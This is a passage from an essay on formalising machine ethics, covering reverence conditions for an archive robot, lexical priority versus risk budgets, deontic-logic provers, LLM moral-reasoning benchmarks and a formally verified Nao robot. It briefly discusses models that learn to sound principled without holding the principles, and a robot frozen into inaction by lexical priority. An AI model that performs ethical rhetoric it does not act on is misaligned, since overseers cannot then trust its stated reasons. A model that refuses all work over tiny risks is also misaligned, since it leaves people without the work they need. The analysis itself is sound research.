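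- **Independence:** the worth that the robot assigns to *x* doesn't derive from the robot's goals. Let W(x|G) be the worth it would assign if its goals were G. Then ∀G (W(x|G) = k), where k is a fixed number above zero.
- **Priority:** the claims of *x* come before everything else. Let D(a) be the probability that *x* suffers damage if the robot does *a*, and U(a) the value of *a* for the robot's ordinary tasks. Then *a* is better than *b* if D(a) < D(b), or if D(a) = D(b) and U(a) > U(b).
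- **Mystery:** the robot believes that there are truths about *x* that it doesn't grasp: Bel ∃p (About(p, x) ∧ p ∧ ¬Bel p).
- **Restraint:** by default the robot doesn't use or alter *x*: refrain(A) ← uses_or_alters(A, x), not licensed(A).
- **Fear:** the robot fears wronging *x*. Let *u* stand for "the robot uses or alters *x* without a licence" and *w* for "the robot wrongs *x*". Then Prob(w|u) ∧ Des ¬w.

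Independence follows the Encyclopedia's point that respect differs from liking and fearing, which come from our own interests. If the archivists change the robot's goal from speed to saving electricity, the scroll's worth must stay the same. A sceptic could answer that protecting the scroll is just one more goal, stored in a different file. That seems true of the machinery, but the separation still matters. A robot that valued the scroll only because visitors ask for it would stop protecting it once the visitors stopped coming.

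Under Priority, any positive worth puts the scroll before every ordinary task, so the size of k matters only when the robot has to choose between two revered objects.

Restraint uses answer set programming, with a safer default than the prayer mat had. If the program can't derive a licence, the robot leaves the scroll alone. But leaving it alone isn't always reverent. A sacred scroll exists for people to read, and reading is a use, so the archivists have to license it. The robot should also move the scroll if the ceiling leaks, which needs a rule such as licensed(A) ← lowers_risk(A, x).

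Restraint also distinguishes respecting a scroll from maximising the number of intact scrolls. Suppose the robot could save two other scrolls from the leak by tearing this one up to plug the hole. A program that minimised total damage would tear it. The licence rule forbids this because tearing this scroll doesn't lower the risk to this scroll. The Encyclopedia also distinguishes respecting something from promoting it. However, if the robot reveres all three scrolls, Priority for each of the other two favours tearing this one, and the definition doesn't specify whether Restraint or Priority takes precedence.

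The definition separates reverence from caution. A laboratory robot might put the safety of a flask of unknown virus before everything else, believe that there is much about the virus it doesn't know, and keep its grippers off the flask. This robot has Feinberg's *respekt* but not reverence. It fails the Independence condition because the virus has no positive worth for it, and the Fear condition because it fears an infection rather than wronging the virus.

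The five conditions work less well for people. A robot that treated every stranger as Kant requires might satisfy them all, but we wouldn't normally say it reveres strangers. The conditions leave out that the object of reverence is greater than the agent. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci distinguishes hierarchical from egalitarian respect and argues that the hierarchical kind is older and more basic. Reverence is hierarchical. We could add the condition that the scroll's worth exceeds the robot's own, but an expensive vase could also meet that condition, and few people feel small in front of a vase as they would in front of something they revere.

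### Believing in truths one can't name

Mystery looks paradoxical because the robot is supposed to believe both that something is true and that the robot doesn't believe it. No agent with consistent, self-aware beliefs can do this for a particular statement. Suppose one word on the scroll has faded, and the robot knows only that it was "light" or "law". Let *q* stand for "the word was 'light'".

1. Bel (q ∧ ¬Bel q) (supposition)
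2. Bel q (from 1)
3. Bel ¬Bel q (from 1)
4. Bel Bel q (from 2, because the robot is aware of what it believes)

Lines 3 and 4 attribute contradictory beliefs to the robot, so the supposition is impossible. The same proof works for any other statement in place of *q*.

The general claim is nevertheless consistent, and a model with two worlds is enough to show it. The robot considers both worlds possible, and each is possible from the other.

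| World | Faded word | A truth that the robot doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | "light" | The word was "light" |
| w2 | "law" | The word was "law" |

In both worlds, the robot doesn't believe that the word was "light", because it considers w2 possible, and it doesn't believe that the word was "law", because it considers w1 possible. Each world therefore contains a truth about the scroll that the robot doesn't believe. Since this holds in every world it considers possible, the robot believes that there is such a truth, but it can't tell which one it is.

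Logicians call a general belief *de dicto* and a belief about a particular item *de re*. If you hear footsteps upstairs, you know that somebody is there, but you may not know who. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025) gives a logic with separate operators for *de dicto* and *de re* awareness of another agent. Mystery requires a *de dicto* belief without the corresponding *de re* belief.

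The condition is too easy to satisfy, though. A robot that doesn't know a doormat's weight also believes there is a truth about the doormat that it doesn't believe. We could restrict About(p, x) to truths that bear on the object's worth, but somebody would then have to specify which truths those are.

Failing to grasp something also differs from failing to believe it, since a robot can store the sentence "the scroll is holy" and derive consequences from it without understanding it. A stronger version of Mystery would require truths that no sentence in the robot's language can express. If there are infinitely many possible worlds and a proposition is a set of worlds, some propositions can't be expressed, because there are more sets of worlds than sentences. This version is closer to Keltner and Haidt's need for accommodation, because the robot would have to extend its language to express such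 a truth.

Alternatively, a learning system could treat accommodation as a prediction error that no adjustment of its present model removes, so that only a new kind of model would help. But static from a broken camera could produce the same error without inspiring awe.

Mystery may not be necessary. Quinn recalls being awestruck when a teacher first took him through a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems can't prove, and he presumably followed the proof. Woodruff's conditions also allow this, because incomplete understanding is only one of his four alternatives. The condition is probably still worth including for a robot in an archive, because a machine that believes it has missed something about the scroll has a reason to ask before it acts.

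### The robot and the scroll

Priority is the condition most likely to cause trouble in practice. Suppose the scroll lies open on a table in an aisle, and the robot earns one point for every file it fetches.

The simplest program gives damage to the scroll a weight, say 100 points. If the table blocks the only way to 101 files and the robot can get past only by tearing the scroll, it tears the scroll, because it gains 101 points and loses 100. With a weight of a million, it would still tear the scroll for 1,000,001 files. Any finite weight therefore gives the scroll a price in Kant's sense, because enough files can outweigh it. According to the Encyclopedia, Kant holds that a person has a dignity above all price, which nothing else can replace or outweigh.

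Priority makes the order lexical, like the order Maṇḍana needed for bad karma and worldly benefits, so no number of files can now outweigh any increase in the risk of damage. But suppose that rolling past the table carries a one-in-a-million risk of knocking it over, while waiting at the charging station carries none. The robot will wait however many people need their files, and if every route passes the table, it will never leave the station.

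Waiting is rarely free of risk either. If the ceiling might leak, and another inspection would lower the risk by one in a billion, the robot has to inspect the ceiling before it fetches anything, and then look for another precaution. Ordinary tasks affect its choice only when two options carry exactly the same risk, and calculated probabilities are seldom exactly equal. So under lexical priority, the robot does nothing if that is the safest option, and otherwise keeps taking precautions instead of doing its tasks.

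A natural repair is to ignore small risks, but these accumulate over many moves. The archivists might permit any move with at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of damage. If the robot makes 10,000 moves at that limit, and the risks are independent, the chance that it damages the scroll at least once is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. At 100 moves a day, the robot would make that many in 100 days.

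The limit also depends on what counts as one move. A robot that may not take a risk of 1 in 1,000 could divide the manoeuvre into ten moves with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each. The total risk would be almost the same.

Limiting the total risk is better. If the archivists accept a 1% chance of damage over the robot's 10,000 moves, each move can carry a risk of at most about one in a million. This table assumes that every file takes one move and that waiting is safe.

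| Rule | Highest risk the robot takes for one file | Chance of damage after 10,000 files at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 100 on damage | Just under 1 in 100 | Practically 100% |
| Lexical priority | None | 0%, but it fetches no files |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 per move | 1 in 10,000 | About 63% |
| Total limit of 1% | About 1 in a million | About 1% |

The total limit has to apply to the scroll and not to each robot, since ten robots allowed a 1% risk each could together bring the chance of damage to nearly 10%. It should also count only the risk that the robots add. Otherwise, rescuing the scroll from a leak could use up the whole allowance.

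The robot now accepts a 1% chance of damage in return for 10,000 files, so one could object that the scroll's safety can again be traded for files. But the total limit keeps the risk at or below 1%, however many files are at stake. With a weight of a million instead, the robot would accept the certain destruction of the scroll in return for 100 million files.

Strict lexical priority doesn't match how reverent people behave. They carry scrolls, unroll them and read from them, all of which can cause damage. They presumably accept the risk because scrolls are meant to be read. A sensible program would therefore allow the machine more risk when it brings the scroll to its readers than when it rolls past with parcels. A limit of this kind would have to replace the formula for Priority, while Restraint would still forbid deliberate damage. Someone would have to choose the percentages, since no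 account of reverence supplies them.

### Why this scroll?

The five conditions describe how the robot treats a revered object, but not why the object deserves reverence. The programmer types in k, and the program would run equally well with an ordinary object in place of the scroll. According to the Encyclopedia, respect needs reasons, and those reasons generalise. If a feature justifies respect for one object, it justifies respect, other things being equal, for everything with that feature. If the robot reveres the scroll because it is old handwritten parchment, the robot should also revere medieval tax records.

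The feature could instead be that a community holds the scroll sacred. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a river with a similar status. In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people. In the account the paper draws on, the river has shaped the people's identity for generations, and they owe it guardianship in return. Leibo and colleagues treat such a status as one that communities confer rather than discover.

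This answer suits a programmer, because a machine can look up a status that a community has conferred. It wouldn't satisfy Woodruff, who argues that custom alone can never deserve reverence. Most worshippers would also say they revere the scroll because it is holy, not the other way round. The programmer can instead enter "the scroll is holy" as a premise. The robot can then give the believer's reason, though it can't check whether the scroll is holy.

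The formulas also don't establish whether the robot feels anything. Even in the formal definition of admiration, Θ only marks that an agent responds emotionally, without analysing the feeling. Govindarajulu and colleagues note in the earlier version that an agent for which Θ never holds is never emotional. According to PhilPapers, Kant holds that having the attitude of respect is the same as having the feeling. On that view, a robot without moral feeling couldn't have the attitude, whatever formulas it satisfied. If a programmer added a predicate Awe(r, x) and set it to true for the robot and the scroll, the robot would handle the scroll exactly as before unless some other rule used the predicate.

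## Turning real situations into formulas

The archive robot's rules mention scrolls, damage and licences, but its camera supplies only pixels. Before a prover can derive anything, a person or another program has to decide whether a movement of the gripper uses the scroll, rescues it or desecrates it. The prover uses that decision as a premise, as it did the camera software's identification of the prayer mat.

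A program can learn to recognise a mat mostly from how it looks. A lie, a joke or a desecration is harder to recognise, because it depends on what people intend, what they believe and what the act means to them.

### One act, three descriptions

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, describe a woman with late-stage dementia who wakes up terrified every morning and asks where her husband is. He died five years ago, but her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Suppose a care robot gives the same answer, *a*, and that its code contains three invented rules:

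- forbidden(X) ← lie(X)
- obligatory(X) ← relieves_terror(X)
- permitted(X) ← pretence(X)

| Description | Fact entered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot tells her something false so that she will believe it | lie(a) | Forbidden |
| The robot calms a terrified patient | relieves_terror(a) | Obligatory |
| The robot plays along with the world she thinks she is in | pretence(a) | Permitted |

The robot does the same thing in each row, and the prover makes no mistakes. The verdict depends on which fact somebody entered. The first two descriptions are true, but the third is debatable, because people who pretend together usually both know they are pretending, and she doesn't.

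Entering every description doesn't help much, because the answer is then both forbidden and obligatory, and the program needs a rule for resolving the conflict. No list of descriptions is complete either, since the robot is also using its battery, mentioning a shop and deceiving someone who can't consent. Whoever decides which of these to enter has already made part of the moral judgement. Staying silent isn't neutral, since it can be described both as avoiding a lie and as leaving a dying woman in terror.

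### Tailored maxims

An agent can exploit this freedom of description, because Kant's universal-law test applies to maxims and the same act can fall under many of them. "When I'm short of cash, I'll falsely promise to repay a loan" fails the test because lenders would stop believing such promises. But a maxim of doing this only on 3 March, and only to a lender called Jan who owns a green bicycle, passes because hardly any lender would notice if everyone adopted it. This problem is known as the tailoring objection, and one of the Kantian provers leaves circumstances out of maxims to avoid it.

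*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) keeps the circumstances but requires an agent to state the most general reasons it believes justify the act. In the paper's example, a thief steals a wristwatch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. His plan has to mention "an item in a shop" rather than "a watch", because his justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch. If everyone stole whenever these reasons applied, shops would install security measures and he couldn't get away with it, so the plan fails.

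This catches a thief who adds details he doesn't care about, since we can change a detail and see whether he still steals. It works less well for a program, because a programmer can make any detail matter. If a robot's code checks the date before it steals, changing the date can change what it does, so the robot passes. It seems right to answer that the date triggers the theft without justifying it, but that answer requires a standard for what can justify an act, and the universal-law test doesn't contain one.

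Narrowing a maxim is sometimes legitimate. Kim and colleagues also consider an ambulance driver who uses the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might ignore them, so the maxim fails the test. If we add "and a patient's life is in danger", it rightly passes. But it would also pass if we added "and the number plate ends in 417", since few ambulances would qualify. Someone therefore has to know beforehand that danger to life is relevant and the number plate isn't.

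### The case against codifying ethics

Philosophers call the morally important features of a situation *morally salient*. Particularists deny that any set of principles can identify these features in advance. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone writes a moral code, applying it mechanically will be wrong in some cases. A virtuous person recognises these cases without consulting a further rule.

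Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature's moral significance depends on its context. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but it stops being one if you learn that she stole the book from a library.

Dancy's view goes further than the point that rules have exceptions. In the medication robot's scores, respecting a refusal always counts in favour of an option, even when the harm outweighs it. On Dancy's view, a refusal by a patient delirious with fever may count for nothing. Some features even count for an act in one case and against it in another. Someone's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. A fixed weight cannot represent a feature whose effect changes from case to case in these ways.

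McDowell's version is harder for logicists to answer. He suggests that the acts covered by a moral word may share nothing that we could state without using moral words. A joke, a silence and a gift can all be cruel, and their cruelty may be all they share. If so, nobody could define cruel(X) in terms of what sensors detect, and a machine could store the principle that cruelty is wrong but be unable to apply it.

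Some of Dancy's examples are easy to encode, because a rule can mention the context:

- reason_to_refrain ← refuses, not undercut
- undercut ← delirious

A reason is *undercut* when something stops it from counting at all. Under these default rules, a refusal counts unless the patient is delirious, and the programmer can add further exceptions later. So examples of reasons that count in some cases but not in others don't prove that ethics can't be codified. Particularists must also claim that the exceptions never run out. They may be right, and the program gives the wrong answer in cases covered by an exception nobody has added yet.

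Pekka Väyrynen defends hedged principles, which refer to whatever makes a feature matter. For example, a refusal might count only when it expresses the patient's own choice. This rules out refusals caused by delirium, drunkenness or threats without listing each exception. However, the program has to recognise when a choice is the patient's own, which is another predicate that is hard to apply.

The most practical reply is to write codes only for narrow domains. A code for medication reminders doesn't have to cover stolen books or torturers. Designers still need a way to detect when a situation falls outside the domain, and some difficulties remain within it, because some patients who take medicine are delirious.

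Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object to particularism on different grounds. They argue that people learn to recognise cruelty from a limited number of examples and then apply the word to new cases, so cruel acts must share some pattern. If they are right, a machine might also learn the pattern from examples, even if nobody could write it down.

### Principles from logic, facts from learning

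Kim and colleagues combine logic with machine learning, but they let learning supply only facts. People state the ethical principle in logic. Applied to a planned action, the principle yields a *test proposition*, a claim that must be true if the action is to be ethical. For the thief, the steps are:

1. The plan is to steal an item on display if he wants it and can get away with it.
2. The principle requires that he can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while his own reasons still applied.
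3. The test proposition is therefore that he could still get away with it even if everyone in his position stole.
4. Evidence about this might come from asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.
5. If they would install security measures, the test proposition is false and the theft is unethical.

They divide the work this way because facts about what people do or approve of don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, and when some of them sent it racist messages, it sent racist replies. Popular opinion can still be a relevant fact. For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap can be acceptable where other drivers expect it, but is dangerous elsewhere.

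The proposal isn't ready for a theorem prover, because Kim and colleagues borrow logical notation without defining a system of proof. Its results also still depend on how a situation is described, as another of their examples shows. A pedestrian steps into the road to catch a bus without noticing a car, and a bystander pulls her back. Their autonomy principle forbids interfering with someone's ethical plan without consent. The bystander interferes with her plan if it is "cross the road to catch the bus", but not if it is "cross if no cars are coming", because a car is coming and that plan doesn't apply.

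Kim and colleagues use the plan with the condition about cars, surely rightly, but a video of her stepping into the road would fit both plans. A learned model could help by predicting what she would say afterwards. It would have more trouble with "informed consent", a term their account also relies on, because deciding whether a frightened or confused person has consented is partly a moral judgement. The learned part of the system would then be making some of the moral judgements that they reserve for logic.

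### Picking out what matters

Kantians such as Onora O'Neill and Barbara Herman hold that principles can't be applied without judgement. In *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, Vaccarino Bremner (2023) argues that this judgement is what Kant calls reflective judgement, which picks out the salient particulars of a situation and forms them into maxims. On this reading, the universal-law test was never meant to select the relevant facts, so a machine that runs only the test lacks the part of Kant's method that selects them and forms the maxims to be tested.

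Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems have no practical judgement, but argues that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, are functionally equivalent to it because they let a system form maxims that take morally salient facts into account. A transformer processes each word using the words around it, so it can treat "refuses" differently when "delirious" appears nearby. This is the sort of sensitivity to context that particularists ask for. But irrelevant words can influence the result in the same way, so we have to test whether a model responds to the relevant ones.

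The evidence is mixed. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Zhu and Lazar's own results are more encouraging. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should make. Leading models' ordinary answers had included roughly 60–75% of these points. When they instead asked models to write the lists themselves, the lists from three leading models contained 84–89% of the philosophers' points on 100 dilemmas.

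They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After these criteria were rewritten, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 71% to 89%.

These are good reasons to think that models can name relevant considerations, but the figures probably overstate how well they do it. Language models rewrote the criteria and judged whether the lists matched. Four small models also scored 81–86%, and two of them beat one of the leading models, so either the task is easy or the judging was lenient. More importantly, somebody had already described each dilemma in words and chosen what to mention, whereas a care robot at a bedside has to make that selection itself.

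### Language models as translators

A language model could leave the reasoning to a prover and only do the translating. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested this on 103 short cases, 47 of them from bioethics. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one leads to the other. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model translates the case into a chosen logic.
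2. A program checks that the formulas are grammatical and consistent.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

For GPT-4o, one of the two models tested, the results depended heavily on the logic.

| Logic | Cases proved | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40% | 3% |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% | 2% |
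| Åqvist's **E** | 51% | 13% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% | 6% |

The other model, from DeepSeek, scored 43% with first-order logic and 77% with standard deontic logic. First-order logic has no operator for "ought", so the model has to add even the link between obligation and permission as an axiom. Standard deontic logic did best despite its paradoxes, perhaps because its formulas are easy to write.

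A proved case may not be a faithful translation of the original explanation. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to give it. The original explanation is that the fever undercuts the refusal, so only the reason to treat remains. No formula connected having a reason to treat with being obliged to treat, though the explanation sounds complete in English. With Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o added that when a refusal isn't autonomous, the duty to promote wellbeing by giving the treatment takes precedence, and Isabelle could then prove the conclusion. With the other three logics, the model never produced a valid explanation of this case.

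The sentence that completed the proof is a moral rule, and arguably the most disputable part of the argument. A doctor might want to know whether the patient had refused the same treatment before the fever. The model was also given the conclusion to support, so it could presumably have written the opposite rule for the opposite conclusion. Farjami and colleagues study only what explains a given decision, not how the cases should be decided. If a robot will act on the result, a person should approve any rule added in step 4. The procedure helps with this because the prover finds the gap and the model proposes a readable sentence to fill it.

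A translator also has to understand words such as "must" and "may". *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 problems, each with a single premise about obligation or permission. GPT-4o got 84% right without examples and 97% after seeing one solved example of each pattern. Most of the models had trouble inferring that something obligatory is permitted, although they tended to accept the equivalent inference that something not permitted isn't obligatory.

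Some of these errors may come from the benchmark's English. GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". The benchmark counts this as a mistake, but "can choose to" suggests that the act is optional, and the permission operator P doesn't imply that. The scoring also depends on the choice of logic. The benchmark treats Ross's inference, from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", as invalid, although it is valid in standard deontic logic.

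Without examples, GPT-4o got 94% right when the content agreed with common sense but only 72% when it conflicted with it. This result matters more for translation, because a translator with the same bias might write a rule that fits common sense instead of the rule in the text. That would be a serious fault when translating religious commands, which can surprise outsiders. The five models tested date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

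### Consistency and rhetoric

A prover also needs a translator that describes the same event the same way each time. Nokhiz and colleagues tested three fairly small language models for consistency. For each of four scenarios, including the dementia case, they wrote three versions of the question for each of three ethical theories, which gave 108 answers across the three models. They translated the answers into modal logic with the help of another language model and looked for contradictions between pairs.

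The highest reported contradiction rate was 78%, in the dementia case with questions worded in terms of duty, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the average was 25% for duty-based questions and 22% for utilitarian ones. Two scenarios produced no conflicts under the duty-based wording.

Even these rates are probably too high. One version of the dementia question asks whether it is right to lie to the mother, and another asks whether it is right to tell her the truth, so a consistent person could give different answers. In one pair, a model wrote first that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against protecting her from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the two conditions aren't identical, but both statements can be true.

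Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are more sceptical still. They collected over 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. Another model graded the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of them in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. Each model's grades hardly varied between dilemmas. Some models also showed what Kasat and colleagues call "moral decoupling", giving high-stage reasons for choices the researchers considered more typical of a lower stage. The researchers take these patterns together as evidence of "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners.

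The steady grades may have a less suspicious explanation, since someone who always argues from principles would get the same grade on every dilemma, even with a different argument each time. The mismatch between reasons and choices is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg graded people's reasons and not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his wife, and people at any stage can argue for or against the theft.

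These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different abilities. A model could list every consideration in the dementia case, as Zhu and Lazar's results suggest, and still reach a different verdict when someone rewords the question. A more direct test of a translator would be to describe one event in many ways and count how often the model enters the same facts. If it enters the robot's answer as lie(a) for one description and relieves_terror(a) for another, the prover will derive that the same answer is forbidden in the first case and required in the second.

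### Principles in ordinary language

Developers of large language models mostly don't use formulas to teach them ethics. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, in ordinary language. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its preferences guide further training. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

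Suppose a constitution includes the principle "treat what people hold sacred with respect". A model trained on it could apply it to a scroll, a grave or the towel a traveller prays on, even though nobody has defined "sacred". A formal code would need a rule or a classification for each. The ordinary-language principle covers many more cases, which is probably the main reason to prefer ordinary language.

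The drawback is that the principle no longer works as a premise. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can derive from them that the model will treat the next sacred object with respect. Kasat and colleagues add that this kind of training rewards answers that human or AI judges find ethically appropriate, so a model may learn to use the language of principles without learning the principles themselves. The description problem also remains. "Don't deceive people" and "relieve suffering" still conflict at the bedside, and the model's answer may depend on which description its training made more prominent.

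| Design | When something unforeseen happens | What a proof can establish |
|---|---|---|
| People write the rules and enter the facts | The program gives no verdict or falls back on a default | The verdict follows from the rules and facts |
| A language model translates and a prover derives | The model usually produces some translation | The verdict follows from the translation |
| Developers train a model on written principles | The model usually produces some answer | Nothing about a particular answer |

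A proof can't correct a bad translation, but a formal record makes the mistake easier to repair. Someone can find the false fact and change it, whereas retraining a model to correct one answer may change others.

For a few high-stakes norms, designers could combine the methods. A trained model could guide the archive robot's general conduct, while a prover blocks any action that breaks a short list of rules about the scroll. The facts for those rules could come from an electronic tag on the scroll and a list of licensed actions, so they wouldn't depend on the model's interpretation. This would work for "don't touch the scroll without a licence" but not for "don't desecrate the scroll", because no tag or sensor detects desecration.

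## Checking the encoded ethics and running it on a chip

Before the archivists switch on a robot whose prover guards the scroll, they should ask four questions about its rules:

1. **Are the rules consistent?** A model finder looks for a situation in which all of them are true. One such situation is enough.
2. **Do they yield the verdicts people expect?** A theorem prover tries to derive each of them, such as "the robot may unroll the scroll for a licensed reader".
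3. **Do they yield verdicts nobody wants?** The prover tries to derive some bad conclusions, while the model finder looks for countermodels to them.
4. **Does the running program obey them?** This needs another kind of tool, because the other checks concern only formulas.

The order of the checks matters because everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent code yields every verdict people hoped for. Skipping the third check is also risky. Singh's Kantian axiom passed all its tests even though it forbade every well-formed maxim.

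### LogiKEy

Few theorem provers exist for deontic logics, and writing one for each logic would take a lot of work. Benzmüller and colleagues avoid that work with a method called LogiKEy, in which they define each deontic logic inside higher-order logic. Higher-order logic can quantify over properties as well as individuals, and it already has good provers and model finders.

The definitions treat a formula as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. Åqvist's conditional obligation O(A|B) then becomes an ordinary statement about worlds, where w ≥ v means that *w* is at least as good as *v*:

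∀w ((B(w) ∧ ∀v (B(v) → w ≥ v)) → A(w))

In words, among the worlds where B holds, A holds in all the best ones. The user types O(A|B) and the program expands it. All of Åqvist's system **E** takes about 30 lines of code. Benzmüller and colleagues also proved that a formula is valid in **E** exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Without this proof, the tools might be testing a slightly different logic.

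LogiKEy has three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in it, and an application. If a test in the application goes wrong, the designer can replace the logic and keep the tools. One of LogiKEy's tests concerns European data protection law. In this test, *l* stands for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and *e* stands for "the company erases Peter's data".

1. Ol (the law requires lawful processing)
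2. ¬l → Oe (the law requires the company to erase data it has processed unlawfully)
3. O(l → ¬e) (a contract requires the company to keep data it processes lawfully)
4. ¬l (the company has processed the data unlawfully)
5. O¬e (distribution, from 1 and 3)
6. Oe (modus ponens, from 2 and 4)

These rules have the same structure as Chisholm's sentences about the neighbours, and in standard deontic logic lines 5 and 6 contradict each other. The model finder Nitpick found no model. This doesn't prove the rules inconsistent, since a model finder searches only limited cases, but a prover then derived a contradiction within milliseconds. It also derived an obligation to kill Mary, another person in the example. When Benzmüller and colleagues switched to **E**, the problem disappeared.

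An absurd query like the one about Mary is an easy way to detect a code from which everything follows. It won't detect a single bad rule, because someone has to think of the bad verdict that rule would produce before the prover can check for it.

### The two robots in intensive care

In the hospital case of Bringsjord and colleagues, one robot could end a patient's life support and another could delay a patient's pain medication. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rebuilt the case in standard deontic logic. Let *t* stand for "the first robot ends the life support", *d* for "the second robot delays the medication" and *b* for "the best outcome comes about". With H and M for the harsh and mild codes, and H⁺ and M⁺ for their longer versions, the codes are:

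- H → Ot
- H⁺ → (H ∧ Od)
- M → O¬d
- M⁺ → (M ∧ O¬t)

Further formulas rank the four possible outcomes. They hold in every acceptable world, so that the prover can combine them with the duties.

| Code | Duties | Outcomes that the duties leave open |
|---|---|---|
| H | Ot | Worst or second worst |
| H⁺ | Ot and Od | Worst |
| M | O¬d | Second worst or best |
| M⁺ | O¬d and O¬t | Best |

The proof for M⁺ is short:

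1. M⁺ (premise)
2. O¬t (from 1)
3. O¬d (from 1, because M⁺ includes M)
4. O((¬t ∧ ¬d) → b) (premise, from the ranking)
5. O(¬t ∧ ¬d) (aggregation, from 2 and 3)
6. Ob (distribution, from 4 and 5)

The prover, Hyper, uses proof by contradiction. It assumes M⁺ and P¬b, "it is permissible that the best outcome doesn't come about", and shows that no model satisfies both. For the other three codes, the corresponding assumptions do have a model. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, report that the proof took about 2.6 seconds.

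A hospital would need to check the combination of codes it installs. If one manufacturer gave the first robot H and another gave the second robot M, the rules would be consistent, but together they would require the second-worst outcome. Even under M⁺, *b* itself follows only if the robots do their duty.

Furbach and colleagues use the same method to find redundant norms. They remove a norm from the code and add its negation. If the result is inconsistent, the norm already followed from the others, which often means that someone has mistranslated it.

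### Testing the logic itself

The philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst designed a robot that would choose its own logic. It combines Ernst Mally's principles of 1926, the first system of deontic logic, with seven different logics of "if" and "not", one at a time. A separate module then tests four formulas in each combination:

- A → OA, "whatever is the case ought to be", must not be provable.
- OA → A, "whatever ought to be is the case", must not be provable.
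- O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB), "a duty to do one of two things is a duty to do a particular one", must not be provable.
- OA → ¬O¬A, the no-conflict axiom, must be provable.

A prover and a countermodel finder work on each formula at the same time until one finishes. Some answers took seconds, but two proofs took several hours and ran to about a hundred lines each. KR was the only one of the seven logics to pass all four tests.

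KR includes the axiom that a contradiction implies everything. Combined with the no-conflict axiom, this would again let the robot prove that it ought to break a window if the household gave it two contradictory orders. Lokhorst offers the design only as a proof of concept, and someone could add a fifth test for this problem. But the person who writes the tests would then be choosing the logic, with the robot only carrying out the comparison.

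### A formally verified robot

For the fourth check, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, gave a Nao robot an ethical layer. It sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. It has four modules:

- The **simulation module** predicts where each task would leave the robot and a nearby human.
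- The **planner module** proposes new tasks if all the existing ones would leave the human in danger.
- The **ethical decision module** compares the predictions and picks a task.
- The **ethical black box** records the data and the reasoning, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

The ethical code is Asimov's three laws, which Bremner and colleagues chose because they are familiar, not because they are good. The decision module compares tasks first by danger to the human, then by how well they carry out an order, then by danger to the robot. Two tasks that both keep the human beyond a set distance from danger count as equally safe. Without this threshold, the ranking would be strictly lexical, and keeping the human a millimetre farther from danger would outweigh any order, as it would for the robot with the scroll.

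In the trials, a second Nao played the human and walked towards an object labelled dangerous. The ethical robot walked into its path, and the second Nao stopped. When the "human" had also ordered the ethical robot to go to the dangerous object, the robot rescued the "human" first and then obeyed.

A few successful trials don't show what the module would do with other inputs. Bremner and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a program that explores every state another program can reach. It gave the decision module every combination of inputs and tested three properties:

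- **First Law:** the chosen task never puts the human in more danger than the alternative.
- **Second Law:** if the alternative would carry out the order better, it would also put the human in more danger.
- **Third Law:** if the alternative would be safer for the robot, it would either carry out the order less well or put the human in more danger.

| Tasks to choose from | Assumptions about the inputs | States | Time per property |
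|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Three | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Comparisons never run in a circle | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

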